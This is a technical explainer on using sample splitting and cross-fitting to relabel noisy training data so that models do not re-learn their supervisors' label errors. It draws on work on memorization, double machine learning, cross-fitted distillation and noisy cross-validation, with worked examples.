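# Sample splitting as a defense against models re-learning their supervisors' mistakes

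## What happens when a model relabels its own training data?

In machine learning, sample splitting means training a model on one part of a dataset and using it to predict labels only for another part. A label is the target attached to an example, such as a class like "cat", a score, or a written response. Splitting can help repair flawed training data. The supervisor that produced the original labels, which may be a person, a hand-written rule, or another model, gets some of them wrong. A model trained on those labels can often produce better ones, but it may simply repeat the supervisor's mistakes on the examples it trained on. Splitting ensures that no model relabels an example whose label it trained on.

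Supervisors often make mistakes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and several sets of human labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of wrong labels in three of these sets at 9%, 17% and 40%. Such errors reduce the accuracy of models trained on them. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of the sentiment labels on a set of reviews cut the accuracy of the small language model Qwen2-0.5B from 94.4% to 57.7%, and that of the larger Llama-2 7B from 94.1% to 85.1%. Typing errors in 40% of the reviews changed each model's accuracy by less than half a point. Individual results deserve little weight (Llama-2 did slightly better with 30% of labels flipped than with none), but accuracy dropped at 40% in all three models tested.

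### The relabelling loop

A supervisor labels a dataset and a first model trains on it. That model then predicts a label for each example, and the developer uses the predictions to replace or adjust the old labels. This step is called relabelling, and it produces the refined training set. A second model trains on the refined set, and the developer can stop there or repeat the process. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses a version of this loop in which the labels are written answers rather than classes.

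A prediction can enter the refined set as a hard label, which is a single answer, or as a soft label, which is a probability for each possible answer. Many methods mix the prediction with the old label instead of replacing the old label entirely. *CrossSplit* (Kim, Baratin and colleagues, 2023) takes a weighted average of the two. Suppose the old label is "dog", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the prediction has a weight of 0.6. The new soft label is then 0.54 for "cat" (0.6 × 0.9) and 0.46 for "dog" (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1).

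A model can correct labels it learned from because it learns from many of them at once. Suppose a supervisor labels 25 near-identical photographs of cats, mislabelling each one as "dog" with probability 0.2, independently of the rest. About five of the labels will be wrong. A model that cannot tell the photographs apart has to give them all the same answer, and the most common label fits best. That label is wrong only if the supervisor mislabels thirteen or more of the photographs, which happens about four times in ten thousand. Relabelling all 25 with the model's answer therefore reduces the expected error rate from 20% to about 0.04%.

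In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect appear in a small language model and then disappear. They trained the model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a wrong sum, and tracked the leading digit of its answers. By training step 4,000, the model gave the correct digit on nearly 100% of the corrupted additions, although their correct sums appeared nowhere in its training data. After step 5,000 that figure began to fall, and by the end of training the model reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly. Relabelling the data with the model's answers would therefore have corrected nearly every leading digit at step 4,000 but almost none at the end of training.

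The averaging argument assumes that the model cannot tell the photographs apart, or at least has not yet done so. A model with enough capacity can tell them apart, and can then give each photograph its own label, right or wrong.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard image networks have, surprisingly, enough capacity to memorize random labels. The researchers replaced the labels in CIFAR-10 with random classes and trained the networks without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes gives. On ImageNet, with about a million random labels from 1,000 classes, the network still reproduced 95.2% of them. The researchers also varied the share of corrupted labels in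 CIFAR-10 from none to all, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level. Regularizers, the usual restraints on overfitting, did not reliably prevent this. With them switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of its random labels.

Relabelling with a network in that state changes almost no labels. Li and colleagues measured the share of training examples on which a model's prediction differs from the label, which is also the share of labels that a full replacement would change. They fine-tuned an image model on the worst of the human label sets for CIFAR-10. In the sample they examined, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. The model disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but with only 0.6% after forty. Across all their noisy versions of CIFAR-10, with between 8% and 58% of labels wrong, disagreement after forty passes never exceeded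 1.9%. A developer who took disagreement after forty passes as a sign of error would have concluded that the data were almost clean.

In both of these experiments, training could have been stopped at an early stage, when the model's answers would have made good labels. Such a stage is common, but not every run has one. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), another study of arithmetic with wrong labels, found models that fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones. They quickly reached 100% training accuracy and improved on test problems only much later, so stopping early would not have produced good labels.

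### What counts as memorization

So far "memorize" has meant fitting a label that the rest of the data does not support. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made this exact. Let S be a dataset of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, let A be a training algorithm, and let h be the model that A produces. The amount by which A memorizes the label of example i is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains on S without example i].

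The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the random starting weights. Their difference is how much more often the model outputs the given label when it is trained with that example than without it. The definition does not use the true class, so it treats wrong and right labels the same way.

Suppose a dataset of animal photographs contains a picture of a cat that an annotator mislabelled "dog". If we train 100 models on the full dataset, 96 of them output "dog" for this picture. If we train another 100 with the picture removed, only 4 do. The picture's memorization value is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. The table adds three more photographs, and all the numbers here and in the table are invented.

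| Photograph | Label | Label correct? | Outputs label, trained with it | Outputs label, trained without it | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, annotator's slip | dog | no | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary dog | dog | yes | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Hairless cat, the only one in the data | cat | yes | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Wolf, from a supervisor who labels all wolves "dog" | dog | no | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

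A high memorization value does not prove that a label is wrong. The hairless cat is labelled correctly, but nothing else in the data would lead a model to predict that label. Feldman and Zhang found many such cases in real data. Computing memorization values directly from the definition would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples, so they estimated them instead. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and, for each image, compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the images had a memorization value of 0.3 or more. On inspection, the images with high values were a mixture of atypical images and outliers or mislabelled ones. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random. Memorizing rare examples is therefore useful,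 and a method that suppressed all memorization would reduce accuracy.

The same subtraction applies to language models, with accuracy measured on a passage of text instead of a class. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this variant under the name counterfactual memorization. How much fine-tuned language models memorize depends heavily on what they have to reproduce. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) used a strict test. They fine-tuned models for a single pass on a million text sequences, prompted them with the first 50 tokens (word fragments) of each, and counted a sequence as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. They left out sequences that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning, which serves the same purpose as the second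 term in Feldman and Zhang's formula. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share memorized ranged from 0.015% on general web text to 4.6% on company emails. The share also grew with model size. Among Qwen-2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it followed a power law with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83, so a model ten times larger memorized roughly 2.5 to 7 times as much.

Those rates are low because the test would not count a model that repeated a supervisor's faulty reasoning in slightly different words. The results differ when the labels are short and the model trains on them several times. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B for six passes on news articles, 37.8% of which had a wrong topic label from human annotators. They then tested whether the model's loss, a measure of how poorly a label fits its prediction, still separated wrong labels from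 right ones. A randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two smaller text models trained for twenty passes on the same articles, the figures were 55% and 46%.

### Memorized errors and systematic errors

The cat and the wolf in the table are both mislabeled "dog", and a model trained on both photographs will output "dog" for each. If each photograph is removed from the training data, the error on the cat almost disappears, but the error on the wolf remains because the other wolves in the data have the same wrong label.

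A memorized error is a wrong label that a model reproduces only because the example was in its training data. A systematic error follows a pattern in the inputs, so a model can learn the pattern and repeat the error on new examples. Ye and colleagues expect most errors in complex written tasks to be systematic, since they come from failures of reasoning or social biases rather than random slips.

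Patterned label errors do more damage than random ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares the two at equal rates in a text classifier that sorts requests by topic. Moving 20% of the labels to random other topics lowered accuracy on held-out requests by 3.4 points. Moving 20% to the topic most easily confused with the right one, so that a block of login questions was labelled as password questions, lowered it by 7.4 points. Each condition was a single training run, but a much simpler word-counting classifier, trained three times on the same corrupted labels, also lost more accuracy from patterned errors (10.1 points) than from random ones (6.9 points).

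Random errors also reduce accuracy on new examples, as the 3.4 points show, but they contain no pattern that a model could use to predict the supervisor's next mistake. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits with randomly corrupted labels. They measured how much the networks' predictions revealed about the wrong labels beyond what the true digit already revealed. This quantity rose on the training images as the networks fitted more of the wrong labels, but it stayed near zero on held-out images with new wrong labels drawn in the same way.

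CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into groups of similar ones, such as kinds of tree. Li and colleagues report that 35% of the wrong human labels for it name another class from the correct group. If errors were scattered evenly over all classes, about 4% would. Annotators evidently confuse similar classes, but most of their mistakes fall outside the correct group.

### Folds, and labelling one half from the other

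Feldman and Zhang's formula compares in-sample predictions, which come from a model that trained on the example, with out-of-fold predictions, which come from a model that did not. Folds are the disjoint parts into which a developer divides a dataset. Cross-fitting rotates the folds so that every example receives an out-of-fold prediction. With four folds, each of four models trains on a different set of three and makes predictions for the remaining fold.

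Li and colleagues trained four such models on each of their noisy datasets. On CIFAR-10, the out-of-fold predictions disagreed with the labels 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points more often than the labels were wrong, whereas the fully trained model's in-sample predictions had disagreed with almost none of the labels. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the four models trained for ten passes and the full model for forty, but none of the four could have memorized the labels in the fold it predicted, however long it trained.

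Fewer folds mean fewer models to train, though each of them learns from less data. The smallest possible number is two, and cross-fitting with two halves goes by the name of cross-labelling here. Its basic form takes four steps:

1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train one model on A and a separate model on B, each with the supervisor's original labels.
3. Use the model trained on A to predict labels for B, and the model trained on B to predict labels for A. If the mislabelled cat is in A, its new label comes from a model that never trained on the annotator's "dog".
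4. Replace or adjust the old labels with these predictions, join the two halves into the refined training set, and train a new model on the whole of it.

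## What does training on one part and labelling another guarantee?

In cross-labelling, every new label comes from a model that never trained on the old one. The new label is therefore statistically independent of the error in the old label if the supervisor's errors are independent across examples.

To make this exact, treat labels as numbers: a score, say, or 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Write the supervisor's label for example i as

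yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here f(xᵢ) is the average label that the supervisor would give to the input xᵢ over many attempts, and εᵢ is the deviation from that average on this attempt. If an annotator who usually recognizes cats mislabels one photograph of a cat, ε is large for that photograph. If a supervisor labels every wolf "dog", ε is zero for wolves, because the mistake is part of f. The guarantee covers only ε, and it requires that, once the inputs are fixed, the deviation on one example carries no information about the deviation on any other.

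Suppose example i is in half B. The model that relabels it trained on half A, so its weights depend only on the inputs and labels in A and on the randomness of training. Its prediction for example i depends only on those weights and xᵢ. None of these depends on εᵢ, so the prediction is independent of εᵢ given the inputs.

This argument holds for any model, even one large enough to memorize every label in its own half. It also covers written answers, for which subtracting f(x) makes no sense, because the new answer is independent of the old one given the inputs. But the labels in B must not reach the model by another route. A developer breaks this condition by training on A and then picking the training length that agrees best with B's labels. The condition on the supervisor can also fail, for example when a tired annotator marks a whole batch too harshly.

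### How much of its own error a prediction contains

For some methods we can calculate exactly how much of an example's error ends up in its own prediction. Nearest-neighbour averaging, linear regression and kernel smoothing all predict weighted averages of the labels they trained on. With the labels in a vector y and the predictions in a vector ŷ,

ŷ = Hy, or, for one example, ŷᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ yⱼ.

The matrix H holds the weights, which depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Its diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the weight that prediction i puts on its own label. Suppose the errors are independent and each has variance σ². With the inputs held fixed, the covariance between prediction i and error i is

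Cov(ŷᵢ, εᵢ) = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Cov(yⱼ, εᵢ) = σ²Hᵢᵢ.

Every term with j ≠ i is zero because the errors are independent, and Cov(yᵢ, εᵢ) is just the variance of εᵢ.

In-sample, Hᵢᵢ varies widely. A model that gives 25 near-identical photographs their average label has Hᵢᵢ = 1/25. In linear regression with p coefficients and n examples, Hᵢᵢ averages p/n. A model that fits every label exactly has Hᵢᵢ = 1, so each prediction contains all of the error in its label. Out of fold, Hᵢᵢ is zero because the model wasn't trained on example i's label, so the covariance is also zero.

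A similar formula holds for neural networks, even though their predictions are not fixed weighted averages of the labels. If the errors are normally distributed and the predictions change smoothly with the labels, Stein's lemma replaces Hᵢᵢ with the average rate at which prediction i changes as label i changes. That rate is again zero for out-of-fold predictions.

In this example, four essays each deserve a 6, and a model cannot tell them apart. The supervisor gives them 6, 7, 5 and 9. The table compares two ways of relabelling them: averaging all four scores, and cross-labelling with essays 1 and 2 in one half and 3 and 4 in the other.

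| Essay | Supervisor's score | In-sample average | Out-of-fold average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.75 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.75 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.75 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 6.75 | 6.5 |

The supervisor overrated essay 4 by 3 points. The essay's in-sample score includes a quarter of that error, 0.75 points, and its out-of-fold score includes none. Splitting moves the error to essays 1 and 2 instead, so essay 1, which had the right score, is now a point too high.

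Splitting makes each new score independent of the error in the old one, but it does not make the new score accurate. Even a model that gives every essay a 5 satisfies the guarantee. Here the out-of-fold scores are slightly worse overall than the in-sample ones (their squared errors add up to 2.5, against 2.25), though both are far better than the supervisor's (11). This is expected, because each out-of-fold score averages two of the supervisor's scores and has an error variance of σ²/2, while each in-sample score averages four and has an error variance of σ²/4. A model that cannot memorize loses data to the split and gains little from it, which is why some stable learners need no split. Splitting does not make a memorizing model accurate either. Suppose each model copies the score of the most similar essay in the half it was trained on. The new score is independent of the old error, but it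 contains the full error of another essay's score, so on average it is no better than the score it replaces.

What independence does provide is an honest comparison between the predictions and the labels. The expected squared disagreement between them is

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(ŷᵢ − f(xᵢ))² − 2σ²Hᵢᵢ.

The terms on the right are the supervisor's noise, the model's error, and a reduction that comes from having seen the label. If the model fits every label exactly, the terms add up to zero and the data look clean. When the model labels examples it wasn't trained on, the reduction is zero, so expected disagreement cannot fall below the noise. Li and colleagues' disagreement rates on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern.

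The zero covariance applies to the prediction itself. If a developer makes the new label by giving the prediction a weight of 0.6 and the old label a weight of 0.4, the covariance between the new label and the old error is 0.4σ².

### Out-of-fold predictions in stacking

Out-of-fold predictions are much older than their use in repairing labels. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, used them to combine several learning algorithms. Suppose two algorithms each predict a number, and a third has to learn how to merge their predictions. It needs training examples that pair the two predictions with the right answer. Wolpert's method produces them as follows:

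1. Leave out one example (x, y) and train both algorithms on the rest.
2. Record their predictions g₁ and g₂ for x. The pair (g₁, g₂) becomes an input for the third algorithm, with y as its target.
3. Repeat this for every example, and train the third algorithm on the resulting set.
4. Retrain the first two algorithms on all the data. For a new input, pass their predictions to the third.

In-sample predictions would mislead the third algorithm. For example, a look-up table reproduces every label it has stored, so the third algorithm would learn to rely on it completely, even though the table is useless on new inputs. Wolpert mostly assumed labels without noise, so the concern was that a model's in-sample predictions would look too accurate, not that the model would repeat wrong labels. Leaving out one example at a time takes one round of training per example. *Issues in Stacked Generalization*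 describes a version with folds, which takes fewer rounds and also retrains the lower-level models on all the data at the end.

Stacking uses the out-of-fold predictions as inputs and keeps the given labels as targets, so wrong labels still harm the model trained on them. Relabelling uses the predictions as targets instead.

### Nuisance functions and own-observation bias

Statisticians had their own reason to keep a prediction apart from the label it will meet. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, use the example of MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs. How does the reward for a job affect the time it takes to fill? Let Y be the logarithm of that time, D the logarithm of the reward, and X the other features of the job, including its text description. The model is

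Y = θD + g(X) + U,

where U is a random disturbance. The researcher wants the single number θ. The function g, which describes how the other features affect the time, is a nuisance function: it has no interest of its own, but the estimate of θ depends on it. Since X includes text, a flexible machine learning model is a natural way to estimate g.

In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways in which errors in the estimate ĝ bias the estimate of θ. Regularization bias arises because flexible models need restraints to keep them from overfitting, and those restraints pull their predictions systematically away from the truth. Overfitting bias, also known as own-observation bias, arises because observation i helped to train ĝ, so ĝ(Xᵢ) contains part of Yᵢ's disturbance.

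Even a very small own-observation effect can do harm. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an estimate that is nearly perfect except that each prediction leans slightly towards its own outcome:

ĝ(Xᵢ) = g(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ)) / N^(1/2 − a),

where N is the number of observations and a is a small positive number. The factor 1/N^(1/2 − a) plays the part of Hᵢᵢ. With a = 0.1 and 10,000 observations it is only 0.025, and it keeps shrinking as the data grow. But the random variation in the estimate of θ shrinks faster, like 1/√N. Measured against that variation, the bias grows in proportion to N^a, and more data make the problem worse. Their simulation of this case showed a clear bias when the same data served both purposes, and none when they estimated ĝ on one half and θ on the other, swapped the halves and averaged the results. They call this procedure cross-fitting. Splitting the sample was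 not new in this field (Bickel and Schick had used it in the 1980s), but the swap means that all the data contribute to the estimate of θ.

Cross-fitting does not reduce regularization bias, because an over-regularized model is biased on every fold. The remedy is orthogonality, which means using an estimating formula that small errors in the nuisance functions barely affect. A naive estimate subtracts ĝ(X) from Y and regresses the remainder on D, so any error in ĝ that is correlated with D directly biases the estimate of θ. The orthogonal version predicts both Y and D from X, then regresses the leftover part of Y on the leftover part of D. Errors in the two predictions then affect the estimate only through their products. If each error is about 0.1, their product is about 0.01. This bias becomes negligible in large samples if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), a much slower rate than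 the n^(−1/2) of a simple average.

Two simulations by Ahrens and colleagues separate these jobs. One isolates cross-fitting by using only orthogonal formulas. It concerns instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through a treatment D. The method predicts D from the instruments and relates the outcome to the prediction, which should be free of the disturbances that D shares with the outcome. An in-sample prediction still contains some of those disturbances. The simulation had 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, of which six mattered, so Hᵢᵢ averages 0.2 in a linear regression of D on the instruments. The true effect was zero. Without cross-fitting, the estimates averaged 0.32 with linear regression and 0.37 with boosted decision trees, and none of the 95% confidence intervals in 1,000 repetitions contained the true value. With five-fold cross-fitting, the averages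 were −0.03 and −0.02, and about 94% and 96% of the intervals contained it. The estimates also became more spread out, with the standard deviation for boosted trees rising from 0.04 to 0.11.

The other simulation estimates the effect of eligibility for a 401(k) pension plan on household savings, whose true value is about $6,889. Regression adjustment predicts each household's savings with and without eligibility. Inverse propensity weighting reweights households by how likely they were to be eligible. Neither method is orthogonal, but an augmented formula that combines the two is.

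| Formula | Orthogonal? | Bias with cross-fitting | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented weighting | yes | $47 | $142 |
| Regression adjustment | no | $595 | $644 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | no | $756 | $747 |

Most of the improvement here comes from orthogonality. Cross-fitting cuts the remaining bias by two thirds when the formula is orthogonal, but makes little difference when it is not. Relabelling by cross-fitting alone resembles the lower rows of the table in that it removes each example's own error but does not protect against a model that is systematically wrong.

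When a method needs two nuisance functions, training both without the target observation may not be enough. *Cross-Fitting and Fast Remainder Rates for Semiparametric Estimation* (2018) finds that training both functions on the same subsample can make the remaining error shrink more slowly than in a simpler cross-fitted estimator. Training them on separate subsamples solves the problem.

The random choice of folds also affects the result. In a study of hospital admissions and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues repeated one estimate with five different splits and got values between $3,204 and $3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure and reporting the median. A refined training set depends on the random split in the same way, and a single run is not enough to measure how much.

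### Cross-fitting a teacher model

Knowledge distillation trains a student model to match the class probabilities that a larger teacher model predicts. Developers often reuse the teacher's training data for this, which amounts to relabelling that data with soft labels. *Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training For Knowledge Distillation* (2022) points out that a teacher trained to convergence is then very likely to have overfitted the examples it labels. Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021) applied cross-fitting to this kind of distillation in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*.

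They treat the student as the target of estimation and the label probabilities as the nuisance function. Let p₀(x) be the true probability of each label given the input x, under the process that produced the labels, and let p̂(x) be the teacher's estimate of it. If a supervisor labels every wolf "dog", then p₀ gives "dog" a probability of 1 on wolves, and a perfect student learns to label wolves "dog" too.

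Their main loss function compares the student's output fⱼ(x) for each class j with the logarithm of the teacher's probability:

loss = Σⱼ ½(fⱼ(x) − log p̂ⱼ(x))².

Let f₀ be the best student that could be trained if p₀ were known, and f̂ the student that standard distillation produces. Theorem 1 bounds the distance between them. Leaving out constants and technical conditions, it states that with high probability

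‖f̂ − f₀‖² ≲ δ² + ‖γᵀ(p̂ − p₀)‖².

The left side is the average squared difference between the two students' outputs on new inputs. The last term is the teacher's error on new inputs, weighted by γ, which reflects how strongly the loss responds to that error. The critical radius δ measures how flexible the models are relative to the amount of data, or roughly how well they could fit pure noise. In standard distillation δ depends on both the student and the teacher, so a very flexible teacher makes the bound large even if its predictions on new inputs are excellent.

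Theorem 5 gives the corresponding bound for the cross-fitted version. The teacher's error remains, but δ now depends only on the student. For one common class of models, δ² is proportional to the number of effective parameters divided by the number of examples, up to a logarithmic factor. If the teacher has 10,000 effective parameters and the student has 100, removing the teacher from δ makes δ² about a hundred times smaller. However, each teacher trains on less data under cross-fitting, so its error p̂ − p₀ may be larger.

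Proposition 3 shows that standard distillation goes wrong in one constructed case, which an upper bound alone would not prove. The teacher is a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of nearby labels. Its weights become infinite at distance zero, so at a training input it returns exactly the label it was given. It predicts well on new inputs, with a squared error that shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)), where d is the number of input dimensions. The student gives every input the same output.

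Suppose, for example, that every photograph has an 80% chance of the label "cat" and a 20% chance of "dog", and that the developer replaces zero probabilities with 0.001 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. On its training data, the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 1 for 80% of the photographs and 0.001 for the rest. The student learns the average logarithm, 0.8 × log 1 + 0.2 × log 0.001 = −1.38, but the right value is log 0.8 = −0.22. For "dog" it learns −5.53 instead of −1.61. Converted back to probabilities, the student's prediction is 98% "cat" instead of 80%, and more data will not change that. A cross-fitted teacher predicts something close to 80% for each photograph, so the student's error shrinks to zero at the same rate as the teacher's. With four input dimensions, a hundred times as much data reduces the squared error about tenfold.

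The example depends on the logarithm. Under ordinary cross-entropy, this student would have learned the average of the teacher's memorized answers, which is 80%, and splitting would not have helped. With that loss, the danger is a student flexible enough to memorize the same answers again. Dao and colleagues note that standard distillation can do better than Theorem 1 implies, and they prove another bound in which a teacher whose probabilities are accurate on the training data does no harm, however flexible the teacher is.

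Proposition 2 covers the opposite failure, a teacher that underfits. It assumes that the label probabilities are the same for every input and that the teacher predicts the average label divided by 1 + λ, where λ is a regularization strength of order n^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.1, a true probability of 0.8 becomes about 0.73. The student's squared error is of order 1/√n at best, although an error of order 1/n is achievable. Splitting the data would not help, because this teacher has memorized nothing and a teacher trained on any other fold would shrink its predictions in the same way.

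The remedy that Dao and colleagues propose is loss correction, their counterpart to orthogonality. It uses the original label y to adjust the student's target from log p̂ to

log p̂ + γ̂(y − p̂).

The fully orthogonal choice is γ̂ = 1/p̂. In the example, log 0.73 is −0.32, and the correction averages (0.8 − 0.73)/0.73, or about 0.1. This brings the target to −0.22, almost exactly log 0.8. But dividing by p̂ can add a lot of variance when a class has a small probability. At p̂ = 0.01, the correction multiplies the gap between the label and the prediction by 100. Dao and colleagues therefore use a smaller γ̂, with a setting α that trades the teacher's bias against this variance.

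Loss correction also partly undoes the benefit of cross-fitting. Since y contains the supervisor's error, the corrected target does too, and its covariance with that error is γ̂σ². This is tolerable for a student that averages over many examples, but one that can memorize its targets could learn the error again.

The experiments used six classification tasks, with ten folds for cross-fitting and five runs of each configuration. Five tasks used tabular data on subjects such as credit risk and income, with random forests (collections of decision trees) as both teacher and student. In the overfitting test, the teacher had 500 trees and the student had between 1 and 40. On the credit-risk data, cross-fitting alone raised the student's AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by up to 4 percentage points over standard distillation. In a separate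 underfitting test, the researchers limited the depth of the teacher's trees. The gains there came from loss correction, and the student outperformed its teacher when the teacher's trees were very shallow.

The sixth task was CIFAR-10. The student was a small image network, ResNet-8, and the teachers were deeper ResNets with 14 to 56 layers. To make the teachers overfit, the researchers switched off the random image flipping and cropping normally used in training. Cross-fitting and loss correction together improved the student's accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points. Most of this gain came from cross-fitting, which helped most with the deepest teachers, and loss correction added a little. At high values of α, training became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply.

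These results support the theory's claim that the two methods address different problems. They are weaker evidence about repairing labels, because the researchers did not corrupt any labels and had to switch off a standard safeguard to produce the overfitting on images.

Developers still use out-of-fold teachers in distillation. In *GoiBERT*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained compact Vietnamese language models with soft labels from a teacher of 559 million parameters. A teacher that large tends to give its own training examples probabilities close to 0 or 1, so for each task they trained five copies, each on four of five folds, and used each copy to label the fold it had not seen. Adding these labels improved five of six results, by up to 3.0 points. The baseline used no teacher labels at that stage, so the comparison does not measure the effect of splitting. The researchers also report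 that the five teachers required substantial resources.

A model can copy a label without being trained on it. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) distils models that take an entire labelled table as context and predict new rows from it. If the row to be labelled is already in the context, the model can look up its label, and it gives that class a probability above 99.9%. For rows outside the context, it typically spreads its probability over two or three classes. Tanna and colleagues split each table into five folds to prevent this, and found no distinguishable difference in accuracy between three, five and ten folds on 20 datasets. They call the split mandatory, but their ablation removes only other parts of the method, one at a time, and never the split itself.

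## Which supervisor errors does a split remove, and which pass through it?

In a hypothetical collection of cat and dog photographs, the most similar photographs always show the same animal. The supervisor mislabels each photograph with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A nearest-neighbour classifier then relabels each photograph with the most common label among the most similar photographs in its training data.

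With one vote, the classifier gives each photograph the label of the most similar photograph in its training data. For in-sample predictions, that is the photograph itself, so the classifier reproduces every wrong label. Cross-labelling takes the vote from the other half of the data, where 30% of the labels are wrong. Only 30% of the wrong labels then stay wrong, but 30% of the correct ones become wrong, so the total error is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3, the same as before.

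More votes reduce the error. With 15 in-sample votes, a wrong label is itself one of the votes, so the majority reproduces it if at least 7 of the other 14 are wrong, which happens 9.3% of the time. Out of fold, the label is not among the votes, so the majority reproduces it only if at least 8 of the 15 are wrong, which happens 5.0% of the time.

| Votes | Wrong labels that return, in-sample | Wrong labels that return, out of fold | Correct labels spoiled, in-sample | Correct labels spoiled, out of fold | Total error, either way |
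|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 16.3% | 8.4% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 15 | 9.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The total number of wrong new labels is the same with and without the split, because the same number of equally unreliable votes decides each label. The split changes which photographs get the wrong labels. With 15 in-sample votes, a photograph whose original label is wrong is three times as likely to get a wrong new label as one whose original label is correct, while with out-of-fold votes the two are equally likely to get one.

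Now suppose the supervisor mislabels 70% of long-haired cats, and that the nearest neighbours of these cats are other long-haired cats. With 15 out-of-fold votes, about 95% of their new labels are wrong, compared with 70% of the supervisor's. Splitting makes the new errors independent of the old ones, and averaging removes errors in the minority among similar examples. Neither corrects errors in the local majority, and averaging makes those more uniform.

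With more than two classes, the correct label only has to be the most common one. If a supervisor mislabels 80% of cats but spreads the errors evenly over nine other classes, "cat" still gets 20% of the votes and each of the others gets about 9%, so enough votes will recover the correct label.

### Keeping the labels that a held-out prediction confirms

Even a single out-of-fold vote is useful if the developer compares it with the old label instead of replacing the label with it. In the cat and dog example, the label and the vote are both correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. When they agree, the label is correct 84% of the time (0.49/0.58), up from 70%.

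*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called noisy cross-validation and calculates how well it should work. The method trains a network on each half of the data, keeps every label that matches the prediction of the network trained on the other half, and sets the rest aside.

Let Tᵢⱼ be the probability that the supervisor gives the label j to an example of class i. Chen and colleagues start from the claim that a network with enough capacity reproduces these rates on the half it did not train on. If the supervisor labels 20% of cats "dog", the network labels about 20% of the held-out cats "dog". The one-vote classifier does exactly this, because it outputs the label of another example of the same class.

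If the supervisor's errors are independent across examples, the label and the prediction are two independent draws from the same distribution. For examples of class i, both equal j with probability Tᵢⱼ × Tᵢⱼ, so

Pr[label = prediction] = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ².

A kept label is correct when both draws equal i, which has probability Tᵢᵢ². Precision is the share of kept labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the method keeps:

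precision = Tᵢᵢ² / Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ², recall = Tᵢᵢ² / Tᵢᵢ = Tᵢᵢ.

Two patterns of error show the range of outcomes when a share ε of the labels is wrong. In symmetric noise, the errors spread evenly over the other c − 1 classes, so the sum is (1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1). In asymmetric noise, all the errors on a class go to one other class, such as "cat" to "dog", so the sum is (1 − ε)² + ε². The table gives an example of each with ten classes.

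| | 50% symmetric noise | 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the prediction | 0.25 + 0.25/9 = 27.8% | 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% |
| Precision | 0.25/0.278 = 90% | 0.36/0.52 = 69% |
| Recall | 50% | 60% |

The symmetric case starts with more errors but ends with far fewer, because two wrong answers about the same cat coincide only one time in nine when the errors are spread evenly. When every wrong answer is "dog", two wrong answers always coincide, so agreement is much weaker evidence that the label is right.

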